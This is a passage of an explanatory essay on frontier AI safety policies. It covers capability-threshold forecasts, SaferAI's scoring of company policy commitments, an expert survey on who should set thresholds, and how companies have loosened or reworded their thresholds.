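A model with a 12-hour time horizon is 1.7 doublings short of a tier set at 40 hours. At METR's three doubling times from January 2026, models would reach that tier in five to eleven months. Even with a range that wide, a developer would know that a safeguard needing a year of work would not be ready in time.

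Developers and regulators can check forecasts of when a company will reach each tier much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. A company that repeatedly reaches tiers earlier than it predicted would have to explain why. Companies could often reach tiers early, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on tests.

### Who sets the line, and who can move it

The same company usually sets the threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed how much companies commit to in their published policies, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

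| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest overall scores | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Score for a company that copied the best practice on every criterion | 54% |
| Stating how much risk is acceptable | All 12 below 25% |
| Monitoring outside changes, such as attackers' skills | 10 of 12 at 10% or less |
| Promising not to interfere with outside testers' findings | All 12 at 0% |

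No company defined acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm would be too high.

The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI helped G42, the company in third place, write its policy. The zeros are harder to dismiss, because a company needs no scientific breakthrough to promise not to interfere with outside testers.

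Experts outside the companies distrust this arrangement. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. On average, respondents opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), supported making thresholds verifiable by outsiders (1.56), and agreed that companies may play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44).

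Respondents were much less sure what should happen when a model exceeds a threshold. The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because respondents considered risk estimates unreliable. They gave moderate support (0.83) to pausing when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company can't provide adequate safeguards. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good tool, so it may overstate support for them. Schuett also co-wrote the paper that recommends combining the two kinds of threshold.

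Companies can also change their thresholds as models approach them. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's policy had two hacking thresholds with numerical benchmarks, but version 3 has only one, without numbers. In its threshold for AI research, the company replaced the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The new wording has no number that outsiders could compare with an estimate like the one METR made for Anthropic.

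Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They accept that a company may revise a threshold because it has learned that the old one was badly placed, and they suggest that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic did give its reasons when it removed the promise to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. One reasonable argument for such a change is that a pause by one company may reduce total risk very little if its competitors carry on.

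The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. But every competitor can make the same argument, so small increases can add up. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, although no company exceeded its limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect others to do so.

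A law that enforces companies' promises doesn't solve this problem if the companies write the promises themselves. California can also fine a large developer for violating its own policy, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A developer can reduce its risk of being fined by making its promises vaguer or removing them.
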